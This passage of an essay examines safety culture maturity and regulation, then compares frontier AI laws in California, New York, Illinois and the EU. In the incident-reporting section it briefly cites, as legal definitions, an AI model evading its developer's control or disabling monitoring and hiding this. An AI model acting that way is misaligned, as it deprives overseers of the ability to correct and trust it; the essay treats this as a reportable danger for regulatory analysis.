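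Evidence about catastrophes is much thinner. Most compensation claims are for ordinary injuries, and a company can work to prevent these injuries while neglecting the danger of an explosion, as happened at the Texas City refinery. Coglianese and Lazer mention that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But OSHA's chemical safety rule dates from 1992 and a similar Environmental Protection Agency rule from 1996, so neither was in place for the first half of that period.

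## How a legal mandate can hold an organisation at the calculative stage

A company that a law has pushed up to the calculative stage has specialist safety staff, a large set of procedures and regular audits. In Hudson's 1999 table, a generative company has a small safety department that advises managers on strategy, and a few procedures that workers learn in training. It holds no separate safety meetings because people raise safety in their other meetings. To become generative, a calculative company has to reduce its safety staff and drop some of its procedures, which the law may not allow.

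### Why the regulator becomes a barrier

Hudson concluded that regulators help a company reach the calculative stage but then become an obstacle to going further. The law often requires the staff and systems that a company would like to drop as it advances. Inspectors have good grounds for insisting on them, since those staff and systems got the company this far. Hudson thought that regulators, with "some honourable exceptions", cared more about the letter of the law than its spirit. Their job is to check whether the company has followed the rule, so they might discourage an experiment that would probably make the work safer.

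In the work permit example, the law might require two signatures on every permit. A calculative company would comply even if its second signatory sat at the next desk and never looked at the valve, but a generative company would break the law if it replaced the second signature with a physical test of the valve.

Hudson's other objection was that the law takes little account of how hard a company is trying. Suppose one oil company writes in its safety plan that it will replace temporary pipe repairs within seven days, and it takes ten. Another allows itself 90 days and takes 80. If the law obliges each company to follow its own plan, the first is in breach and the second isn't, although the first replaces its temporary repairs in an eighth of the time. The first company's lawyers will probably advise it to allow 90 days in next year's plan.

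He wanted regulators to do the reverse. They would praise a company for setting itself an almost impossible standard, would not necessarily blame it for falling short, and might scrutinise more closely a company that comfortably met a low one. He added that no such regime existed.

Neither of his papers names a company that a regulator stopped from improving, so the argument rests on its logic. How much the problem matters in practice depends on the law's wording. Many legal duties only set a minimum. A company can keep a small file of required documents for the inspector and organise its real safety work differently, which costs money and annoys people but doesn't stop the company from climbing the ladder. The two-signature rule is worse because it prescribes how people do the job.

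### Lighter rules for better companies

Hudson's simplest remedy was goal-setting law of the kind Cullen proposed for the North Sea. If the law only requires a company to show that its valves are shut before anyone opens a pump, the company can drop the second signature as soon as it has a better way to show this.

He also wanted regulators to keep threatening the worst companies, but to support the best and occasionally remind them of their own high standards. In 2001 Hudson added that some enlightened regulators already audited advanced companies less often, on the grounds that a well-informed workforce that trusts its managers audits itself all the time. He thought regulators should audit the culture rather than the details of what people do.

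For this, a regulator has to know which companies are advanced, and the available tools for placing companies on the ladder are not good enough. Suppose that ten companies out of 100 are advanced and that an assessment classifies 80% of companies correctly, whichever kind they are:

Advanced companies that pass: 80% × 10 = 8

Other companies that pass: 20% × 90 = 18

The regulator would relax its oversight of 26 companies, and 18 of them would not deserve it. This assumes the assessment is right four times out of five, and nobody has shown that safety culture assessments are that accurate.

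Goal-setting rules may not reduce the paperwork either. *How deregulation can become overregulation*, by Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, draws on 2017 interviews with 35 people at Norwegian salmon-farming companies and ten navigators on coastal cargo ships. The rules in both industries require a safety management system and leave its design largely to the company. Yet the interviewees described a rapid growth of internal rules, many of which didn't fit the job. The researchers attribute this growth to companies arranging work so that it can be audited, managers worrying about liability, and auditors expecting to see documents.

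This is a serious problem for Hudson's remedy. A manager following a rule about fire extinguishers can at least tell when he has bought enough of them, but an anxious manager given a broad goal can't tell when he has done enough, so he keeps adding procedures. We can't tell from the study how common this is, because it used only what the interviewees said about excessive rules. Some of those procedures may also have prevented accidents.

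Not everyone involved wants broader rules. *Systematic Risk Management*, Gunningham's presentation on coal mining in Australia, lists some inspectors, middle managers and the safety leaders of the miners' union as preferring prescriptive ones. A worker who doesn't trust the company has good reason to want a rule that specifies exactly what the company must do.

### Symbolic compliance

A company can also satisfy a mandate through symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible forms that a law asks for with little change in how people work. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do, so many of them set up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures to show compliance. Courts later treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment,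 so employers benefited from having them whether or not they worked.

Safety management has many structures like this. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) argue that organisations manage safety primarily as a performance, and only partly to prevent injuries.

At one Australian mine, every miner had to fill in a card analysing the dangers of the job at the start of each shift, and another before each new task. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) reports that miners readily admitted they often took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in before they had seen the work. An auditor who counted the cards would have found nothing wrong. Many miners said that managers gave them no time for the cards and got angry with anyone who stopped work to write one.

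Defenders of mandates can reply that compliance that starts as a formality sometimes leads to real change. An equal-opportunity office employs people whose job is to think about discrimination, and some of them will push for more than the managers who hired them intended. Most of the Massachusetts plants surveyed said they had acted on at least part of the plans that the law only required them to write. Symbolic compliance also leaves a company roughly as it was before the law, unless the paperwork convinces people that they are safer than they are.

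### One safety system in different mines

The cards come from a study of 13 mines owned by two companies. Gunningham and Sinclair visited each mine for two days and interviewed about a dozen people there, from the general manager to the crew. They did 151 interviews at the mines and another 12 with corporate managers. They and the companies chose the mines together to include both good and bad performers.

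One company, called Minerals Inc in the study, had imposed a single safety management system on all its mines about seven years earlier. Every mine had the same standards, audits and incident database, and the same programme in which managers watched people work and commented on how safely they worked. But on a score that combined injury rates with audit results, the worst of the five mines studied did about twice as badly as the best.

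Gunningham and Sinclair (2011), in *‘Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast’*, give more detail about five mines at one coal company, apparently the same one. A lower score is better:

| Mine | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 51% | 62% | 77% | 96% | 98% |

The law can't explain these differences, because all five mines were in the same jurisdiction. Geology and equipment don't explain them well either, because the two best mines differed from each other physically about as much as they differed from the worst. A and B had also reportedly been among the company's worst mines before the system came in, and a new standard from head office doesn't change a mine's geology.

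Minerals Inc's mines did differ in trust. Workers at the three lower-ranked mines strongly distrusted both the motives and the abilities of their managers, while workers at the two best mines did not. Distrustful workers kept quiet about incidents because they might "get nailed for something", and they ignored procedures that they thought were there to protect managers. At some mines, people passed down stories of old betrayals through generations of miners, and any new safety programme looked like more of the same.

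The system also depended on the deputies, the lowest level of management, who were often the only managers a night crew saw. Most had been promoted from the crews they now supervised and didn't want to lose their friends. When they stopped a job for safety reasons, their bosses sometimes humiliated them for the lost production. Many decided it was safest to do as little as possible with the system. Some middle managers let overdue safety actions pile up because they saw the system as extra work or a way of controlling them.

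At the best mines in both companies, managers answered complaints promptly, even if only to say they would do nothing. They gave crews and deputies more say over safety and backed them up. One mine manager shut down production, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Miners usually resented the observation programme, but workers at another mine welcomed it, mainly because a group of respected miners had joined in early and come to think of it as their own.

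Trust may be a result of good safety as well as a cause, since a fatal accident gives workers reason to distrust their managers. The sample is also small: even if trust had nothing to do with safety, there would be a one in ten chance that the two high-trust mines were the safest two of the five. But mistrust was also common at the second company's lower-ranked mines. And because distrustful workers report less, the real gap between the mines may be wider than the figures show.

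The study contains less evidence about legal mandates than its title implies. Minerals Inc had designed its own system, and one senior manager said that the company didn't worry much about legislation. At the second company, Coal Company, the law had helped to produce a corporate safety programme, but few people at the mines believed in it. The company had left its mines largely alone until several pressures made it centralise, including new regulation that emphasised management systems and a trend towards prosecuting individual managers. One corporate leader admitted that he soon lost interest when he read a systems chart, and many mine managers doubted that head office could run the new standards.

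Mines A and B went from near the bottom of the company to the top under the same standards and audits as the others, which counts against the view that heavy systems hold people back. Gunningham and Sinclair nevertheless warn that surveillance and discipline imply distrust and so tend to produce more of it. If they are right, stricter enforcement could do most harm at the mines where the system is already failing. They don't want to go back to detailed central rules, which they think would suit such varied mines even less.

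### Safety clutter

The miners' cards might have been useful if somebody had allowed time for them. Other safety paperwork would be useless even if people did it conscientiously. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, credit Rae and colleagues with naming this problem in 2018. Safety clutter consists of procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work any safer. It builds up in three ways:

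- **Duplication:** two forms do the same job.
- **Generalisation:** a rule spreads to people who don't need it, as when office staff have to follow a protocol written for dangerous fieldwork.
- **Over-specification:** a simple precaution turns into pages of detail.

Clutter accumulates because adding a safety task is easier than removing one. An accident or a new outside demand prompts managers to add tasks, but hardly anything prompts them to remove any. A manager who abolishes a useless form also takes a small personal risk, because people may blame her if an accident follows, while nobody will blame her for keeping it.

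Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced safety staff and visited 11 North American building sites, where they identified 11 types of safety clutter. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary by an Australian safety body, quotes a safety coordinator on a policy that was "still there" but no longer matched what people did. Clutter takes time from planning the most dangerous jobs, and it may lead people to think a job is safe because the paperwork is complete. But Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't yet show that clutter causes serious injuries. They also warn that a company that removes too much may lose something that was protecting people.

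A trial at Logan Water, an Australian utility, shows how a company can tell the two apart. The utility examined five parts of its safety system, including its permits and a card called Stop Think Act Review. According to Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, a trade-press account, the cards were a waste of time that the utility should abandon, and the permits were strongly associated with clutter but worth keeping, with caution.

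A company can do this itself as long as the law doesn't name the item it wants to remove. If a statute had required the cards, Logan Water would have had to keep them even after finding them useless. The law's share of the clutter is probably modest, since Størkersen and colleagues found that much of the excess came from the companies, but a company can't remove that share alone.

### When a frank record costs more than silence

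Good safety records help a company see what is wrong, and after an accident a court can use them as evidence of what the company knew. The handover notes on Brent Bravo later helped a sheriff establish how long the patch had been leaking. A lawyer who read his findings might advise another company to write vaguer notes.

In an invented example, an engineer considers recording that a valve is badly worn and that the company can't replace it until next year. The note would make crews more careful and cut the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%. An accident would cost the company £10 million, and a court would add £15 million if it found proof that managers had known about the valve. The expected costs are:

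Without the note: 1% × £10 million = £100,000

With the note: 0.5% × (£10 million + £15 million) = £125,000

A company that cares only about money would prefer not to have the note, even though it halves the danger. This is particularly bad for a company trying to move up the maturity ladder, because the higher stages depend on people volunteering bad news.

A different law could reverse the result. Suppose the court adds the £15 million when a company has failed to look for and record the fault, and nothing when it has recorded the fault honestly and warned its crews:

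Without the note: 1% × (£10 million + £15 million) = £250,000

With the note: 0.5% × £10 million = £50,000

Lawmakers can also protect people who report, for instance by stopping prosecutors from using a voluntary report against the person who wrote it. That helps only if managers don't punish the person either. At the low-trust mines, workers feared their own managers at least as much as they feared any court.

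Little direct evidence shows that legal liability keeps things out of the records, partly because missing records are hard to study. The evidence that fear of liability creates extra paperwork is stronger. Størkersen and colleagues report that liability law has led companies to describe tasks in far too much detail, usually to protect management. Both effects could occur in the same company, which would then have long procedures and very few records of what had gone wrong.

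### What BP counted at Texas City

BP's refinery at Texas City had plenty of safety figures before the 2005 explosion. The Baker panel reported in 2007 that BP had taken its improving personal injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. But injury rates can improve while process safety gets worse, because measures such as handrails and safety boots prevent falls and cuts but don't stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid.

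Managers pay attention to injury rates partly because they get a new figure every month. Suppose a refinery cuts its injuries from 20 a year to ten, while neglected maintenance doubles the yearly chance of a major explosion from one in 30 to one in 15. The drop in injuries is easy to see on a graph, but the added explosion risk is almost invisible. The chance of getting through five years without an explosion falls only from 84% to 71%, so managers will most likely see no explosion in that time at either level of risk.

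Organisations still commonly treat total injury rates as a reliable guide to the risk of serious injury. AIHS lists this among the practices that rest on assumptions the evidence doesn't support.

The law's share of the blame at Texas City is harder to judge. American employers have to log injuries for the regulator, which gives managers a ready-made number to watch. But OSHA's 1992 rule on dangerous chemicals already required BP to analyse the refinery's process hazards. BP gave too much weight to injury figures, which were easier to measure. A regulator could ask companies to report something more closely tied to the danger, such as overdue maintenance on safety-critical valves, and that would probably help for a while. But once bonuses or inspections depended on the new figure, managers would have a reason to improve it without maintaining the valves.

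### A legal duty to have a good culture

Companies can comply with most safety law on paper, so lawmakers might try to require the culture itself. Norway has done this for its petroleum industry since 2002. Under Section 15 of the Framework Regulations, which the country's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, publishes, companies must encourage a "sound health, safety and environment culture" in every phase and area of their activities, through continuous work to reduce risk and improve safety. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also has a measure on risk culture.

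Because Section 15 uses the verb "encourage", a company with cynical crews breaks the rule only if it isn't working on the problem, and an inspector can look for that work. The section is therefore less unusual than its title suggests, since it is a management-based duty that applies to culture.

Havtil supervises the culture duty in Section 15 with the same tools as the rest of the regulations. Its website gives guidelines for individual sections along with the audit reports that found breaches of them. An inspector could record a breach of Section 15, but would need specific evidence, such as managers ignoring a survey or excluding the workforce from a safety meeting. Neighbouring sections already cover competence and employee participation, so many of these failings would also break another rule. The culture duty may be most useful in giving inspectors a reason to ask questions that no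 other section covers.

A company can also easily respond to such a duty with documents. It could show an inspector a survey like the favourable one from Snorre Alpha, done a year before the platform's gas blowout. The rule was in force at the time, but one platform is not enough evidence that the rule failed.

There is also no good way to measure what the duty has achieved, because it applied to the whole Norwegian industry at once and left no similar group of companies without it for comparison. Norway's Office of the Auditor General investigated the regulator's supervision, mainly for the years 2013–2017, but it examined whether supervision as a whole protected people and the environment as parliament had decided. Even a clear answer would not separate the effect of Section 15 from that of all the other rules.

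### Which obstacles come from the law

A mandate holds a company at the calculative stage if it would stop or punish managers who sincerely wanted to move up the ladder. A law that prescribes particular staff, forms or procedures can do this, because managers would break the law by replacing them with something better. A law that treats a frank record as an admission of guilt can do it too. Penalties for missing a self-imposed target hold a company back less. They give it a reason to publish modest targets, but it can still pursue ambitious ones in private.

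Symbolic compliance does not prevent a company from moving up the ladder. A new manager could have made the same cards useful by giving the miners time to fill them in at work, and BP was free to look beyond its injury rates. The law failed to move either company up, but both could have moved up without any change in the law. Clutter comes partly from the law and partly from the company, which can remove whatever it added itself. Mistrust between workers and managers is usually older than the mandate, although heavy enforcement may deepen it.

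Many companies would stay at the calculative stage even without these obstacles, because it is comfortable. In companies that want to move beyond it, managers can deal with most of the obstacles themselves. The rest require a change in the law or in how regulators and courts apply it, such as letting a company drop a required procedure once it has shown that another works better.

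## What the AI laws require, duty by duty

California, the European Union, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to plan for severe risks. The laws leave much of the plan to the developer, just as US food law lets a meat plant choose its own control points. Between them, the laws contain six kinds of duty: to publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, submit to audits and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

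None of these laws ranks companies by safety culture, so matching a duty to a rung of Hudson's ladder is a matter of interpretation. The match describes only what the law requires, and a developer can do the minimum or go well beyond it.

### Who has to comply, and since when

California's law, SB 53, was the first of the three state laws to take effect. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

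The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

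New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and definition. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

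Illinois followed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls state AI laws an "emerging patchwork". Both are partly right, because the three states list the same ten headings for a framework, almost word for word, but only Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

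Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the Commission's list. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's duties some other way.

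| | California | European Union | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ creates a presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Higher tier for later violations |

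The American fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, whereas a European fine could reach $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. But a court might count several violations separately, and the publicity could cost more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers in California also have to report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

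Authorities have had little time to enforce these laws. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and by October 2026 that power had been in effect for nine months. The Commission's powers had been in effect for two months. They include demanding information and recalling models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Writing and publishing a framework

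Under SB 53 a large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside assessors, its internal governance and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with its reasons. It must also publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments.

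Many leading developers had a framework before any law required one. METR, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and set them beside the wording of SB 53 and the Code. The table gives METR's counts for the main elements, with the closest legal requirement for each.

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 | SB 53 | EU Code |
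|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Describe how the company sets them | Measurable risk tiers, including one the model hasn't reached |
| Protection of the trained model from theft | 11 | Describe the practices | Set a security goal and meet it |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Describe the review before release | Release only if the risk is acceptable |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None | Continue only if the risk is acceptable |
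| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | None | Report how testers did this |
| Accountability | 12 | Describe internal governance | Assign responsibilities at every level |
| Updates | 12 | Review every year | Assess at least every 12 months |

Every framework addressed accountability and updates, but a third had no conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether an element was present, not how demanding it was, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. Still, a developer could address all ten of SB 53's subjects without stating when it would halt development. For a company that already had a framework, the more important change is that it can now be fined for breaking it.

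By Hudson's later test, the duty to write and publish resembles the reactive stage, since a document shows only that a system is in place. The Code is closer to a calculative safety system. Under its text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory identifies the risks from its model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Shell's hazard analysis worked in much the same way.

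Developers can also start from a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) supplies wording, marks which parts come from the Code, SB 53 or neither, and leaves blanks where the company gives its own reasons. METR warns that it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A template can show a new developer what it has overlooked. But calculative companies like ready-made standard procedures, and one that only filled in the blanks would have a framework its own researchers had hardly thought about.

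### Following the framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and New York and Illinois use the same words. A company can therefore violate the law by failing to keep a commitment in its framework, even if no law required it to make that commitment.

The Code sets out in more detail what following a framework involves. A signatory runs light tests at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before release. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. At least once a year, it also checks whether it has followed the framework, records each departure and the reason for it, and plans how to prevent future ones.

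This duty fits the calculative rung, where people actually use the system. To reach the proactive rung, the system would have to change what the company does, for example by delaying a model that managers wanted to release. The Code requires such a delay when a model fails the company's test of acceptable risk, but the company writes that test and could set a limit that none of its models is likely to reach for years. The Code makes this harder by requiring the company to justify its limits and leave a safety margin for errors in its testing.

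### Reporting incidents

California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

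The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but had not yet harmed anyone, a signatory to the Code would have to report the theft within five days. In California, the theft would count as a critical safety incident only if it resulted in death or injury.

If a model disables the monitoring of its work and hides this from its developer, that can also count as an incident in all three states, even if no one has been hurt. The behavior must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

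Most of the states' triggers resemble the reactive rung, since they apply only after harm. The deception trigger is closer to the proactive rung because it makes a warning sign reportable. The Code's treatment of near misses is also closer to that rung, since a near miss can require a company to reassess its framework. Signatories must also analyse the root causes of serious incidents, which a calculative company might do thoroughly without changing anything.

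Other developers may learn little from the reports. The states keep them out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, the first due from California by January 2027. Because the laws cover so few companies, anonymising an incident may mean removing many of the details that would make it useful to others. But confidentiality could make companies franker. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which addresses the fear that a frank record will become evidence. It is unclear how far that statement would protect a company in court.

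### Protecting people who raise concerns

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on the investigation and on what it has done. Directors and senior officers see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. The fitter at the calculative company never heard what happened to her near-miss card, but under this rule the company would have had to update her every month, even if it had done nothing.

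These special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A product engineer who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has protections too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section heading for whistleblowers, so employees there may depend on other employment law. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter thought Europe's protections also had gaps, and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

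The ban on retaliation is aimed at the pathological rung, where people are punished for reporting problems. A law can stop a company from dismissing someone for a report, but it can't make colleagues welcome it. The monthly update is closer to the proactive rung, since it keeps the person who raised the problem informed.

### Submitting to an audit

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, bars any financial interest between developer and auditor and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have technical expertise available and gets the unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the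 audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit report covers whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements and why, and how well its internal controls work, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. An auditor who checks this authority carefully might find that a safety manager can't delay a release, even if the organisation chart suggests they can.

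The Illinois audit duty still belongs on the calculative rung, because the audit checks whether the company has followed its own framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this kind of check from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep people safe. A company that perfectly followed a weak framework could pass an Illinois audit.

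A September 2026 White House accord, signed by six technology companies, also provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

### Promoting a "healthy risk culture"

Only the EU Code addresses culture directly. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take steps to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives seven examples of indicators.

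| Indicator in the Code | Closest rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set "the tone", for instance by communicating the framework to staff | Calculative | Information flows down from managers |
| "Clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk" | Proactive | People at a calculative company don't challenge targets |
| Incentives and independence that encourage an "unbiased assessment" of risks | Calculative | It protects the judgement of specialist staff |
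| Anonymous surveys find staff "comfortable raising concerns" and aware of how to do so | Proactive | Workers trust managers enough to bring bad news |
| Reporting channels are "actively used" and reports "acted upon appropriately" | Calculative, then proactive | People use the system, and then it changes what they do |
| Workers hear about the whistleblower policy every year | Reactive | A policy exists and staff know about it |
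| "Not retaliating in any form" against people who inform the authorities | Reactive | It rules out pathological treatment of messengers |

The indicator on reporting channels is the most useful, because meeting it requires that people use the channel and that their reports lead to changes. A channel with two reports a year would fall short, and so would a busy one that changed nothing.

But these are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could point to an annual email about the whistleblower policy and a speech by its chief executive. Surveys have problems too, as the favourable one on Snorre Alpha showed. Like Norway's rule for its petroleum industry, the Code calls for a company to work on its culture but doesn't require any particular result. It is also narrower than Hudson's idea of culture, because it concentrates on people with assigned responsibilities for risk, while he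 wanted the whole workforce to take part.

The measures around it are more conventional. Under them, a signatory agrees to assign responsibility for risk at every level and to give the people who hold it enough money, staff and computing power. A company can satisfy them by appointing a senior manager who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or products. This would give it the well-accepted safety department of the calculative stage.

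### Why a vague promise is safer than a precise one

When a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to be careful about what it promises. Take a hypothetical developer that releases ten models a year. It usually gives outside experts 25 working days to test a model, but twice a year it runs short of time and gives them 15. It could publish one of two sentences:

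- **Precise:** "Outside experts will test every model for at least 20 working days."
- **Vague:** "Outside experts will test every model for an appropriate period."

The attorney general has a good chance of proving that 15 is less than 20, say 50%. Proving that 15 days was not "appropriate" is much harder, so give that a 5% chance. At California's maximum penalty, the expected cost each year is:

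Precise promise: 2 × 50% × $1 million = $1,000,000

Vague promise: 2 × 5% × $1 million = $100,000

The testing is identical, but the precise sentence costs $900,000 more. A careless rival might use the vague sentence and never allow more than five days for testing. Even if such short tests doubled the chance of a penalty, the rival's expected cost would be 10 × 10% × $1 million = $1 million, no more than that of the developer that usually allowed 25 days and put a number in writing.

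A precise promise is risky only if the company might miss it. This developer could promise at least ten days and never pay anything, just as the oil company that allowed itself 90 days for a pipe repair stayed within the law, but ten days would look unimpressive. Vague wording lets a company sound careful without committing to a number that it might miss or that critics might find too low.

SB 53 adds to the incentive. It excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. A company that sincerely intended to allow 20 days but allowed only 15 would still be in breach, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

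A precise rule also helps a researcher under pressure to finish early, who can point to "20 working days" more easily than to "an appropriate period". If the developer thinks this benefit is worth more than $900,000 a year, it will publish the precise version anyway. It might instead keep the 20-day rule in an internal manual and publish the vague one, which preserves much of the protection but prevents outsiders from checking whether the rule is followed. The fine may hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue, but the embarrassment of having broken its own safety rules could matter a lot, which is another reason to publish the vague version.

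Developers used cautious wording before any of these penalties applied, so the laws can't be the only cause. In METR's comparison, xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing these risks is still developing, which is reasonable, since a number chosen too early could be wrong. Precise thresholds are still possible, though. METR's example framework sets one at the point where a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

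### Provisions that push the other way

Requiring minimum content is the simplest remedy and does the least. SB 53's ten headings prevent a company from omitting outside testing altogether, but one vague paragraph might satisfy the requirement to describe how it "approaches" the subject. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks identical, but a court could give New York's extra words some weight. If it did, writing "an appropriate period" in a framework might itself be a violation, because New York can also fine a company for failing to publish a compliant document.

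The Code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers. A company has to define at least one tier that its present models have not reached, state what safeguards that tier would require, and estimate when its models might reach it. This makes the thresholds more precise, but the length of testing could remain vague.

The Code has a different remedy for low promises. It requires a framework to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, meaning the methods that developers accept as best at the time. If other companies allow 30 days for outside testing, a promise of ten will probably fall short. But developers partly set this standard themselves, so it could drop if they all cut their testing together.

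Regulators can also read the frameworks and object. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it, and normally a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. An official could then ask what "appropriate" meant and how the company had decided. New York's new oversight office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and large developers will pay its running costs. No California agency has the routine job of approving frameworks, so the attorney general would have to challenge a vague one in court.

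Review requires enough staff, as the slow inspections of US meat plants showed. The experts who drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They meant the chapter for about five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the EU's training threshold within a few years.

Companies can also revise a promise that turns out to be unrealistic. The developer could reduce 20 days to 15 as long as it published the change and its reasons. This makes it less risky to promise a specific number at the start. It also lets the public see the reduction, whereas a company that had promised only "an appropriate period" could make the same cut without telling anyone.

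The Code also recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and a signatory can replace many of the listed security measures with others that meet the same goal. A developer that wanted to drop a useless procedure would therefore have an argument to make to the AI Office, unlike the generative company with the two-signature rule.

### Three ways to review compliance

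An audit can strengthen the incentive to be vague. If the Illinois auditor raised the chance of proving a missed 20-day promise from 50% to 90%, the precise sentence would cost the hypothetical developer $1.8 million a year at the same penalty. The vague sentence would cost about as much as before unless the auditor objected to the wording. The incentive therefore depends heavily on how the auditor turns a framework into criteria to check. Homewood and colleagues give three ways to do this, which would have very different results for the developer's vague promise.

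A reviewer can grade the commitments directly, by reading each sentence and judging whether the company has kept it. This is quick and stays close to what the company published. But vague frameworks will tend to pass. If a company promised experts "an appropriate period" and they had 15 days, the reviewer can hardly conclude that it broke its promise.

The commitments can be turned into controls, which are specific things to check. The testing promise might become four controls: the experts got the final version of the model, they had at least 20 days, they reported before the release decision, and a named manager answered their findings. Somebody then has to decide what "appropriate" means, which removes much of the advantage of vagueness. But the review could become like the audit of the work permits, which checked only the signatures.

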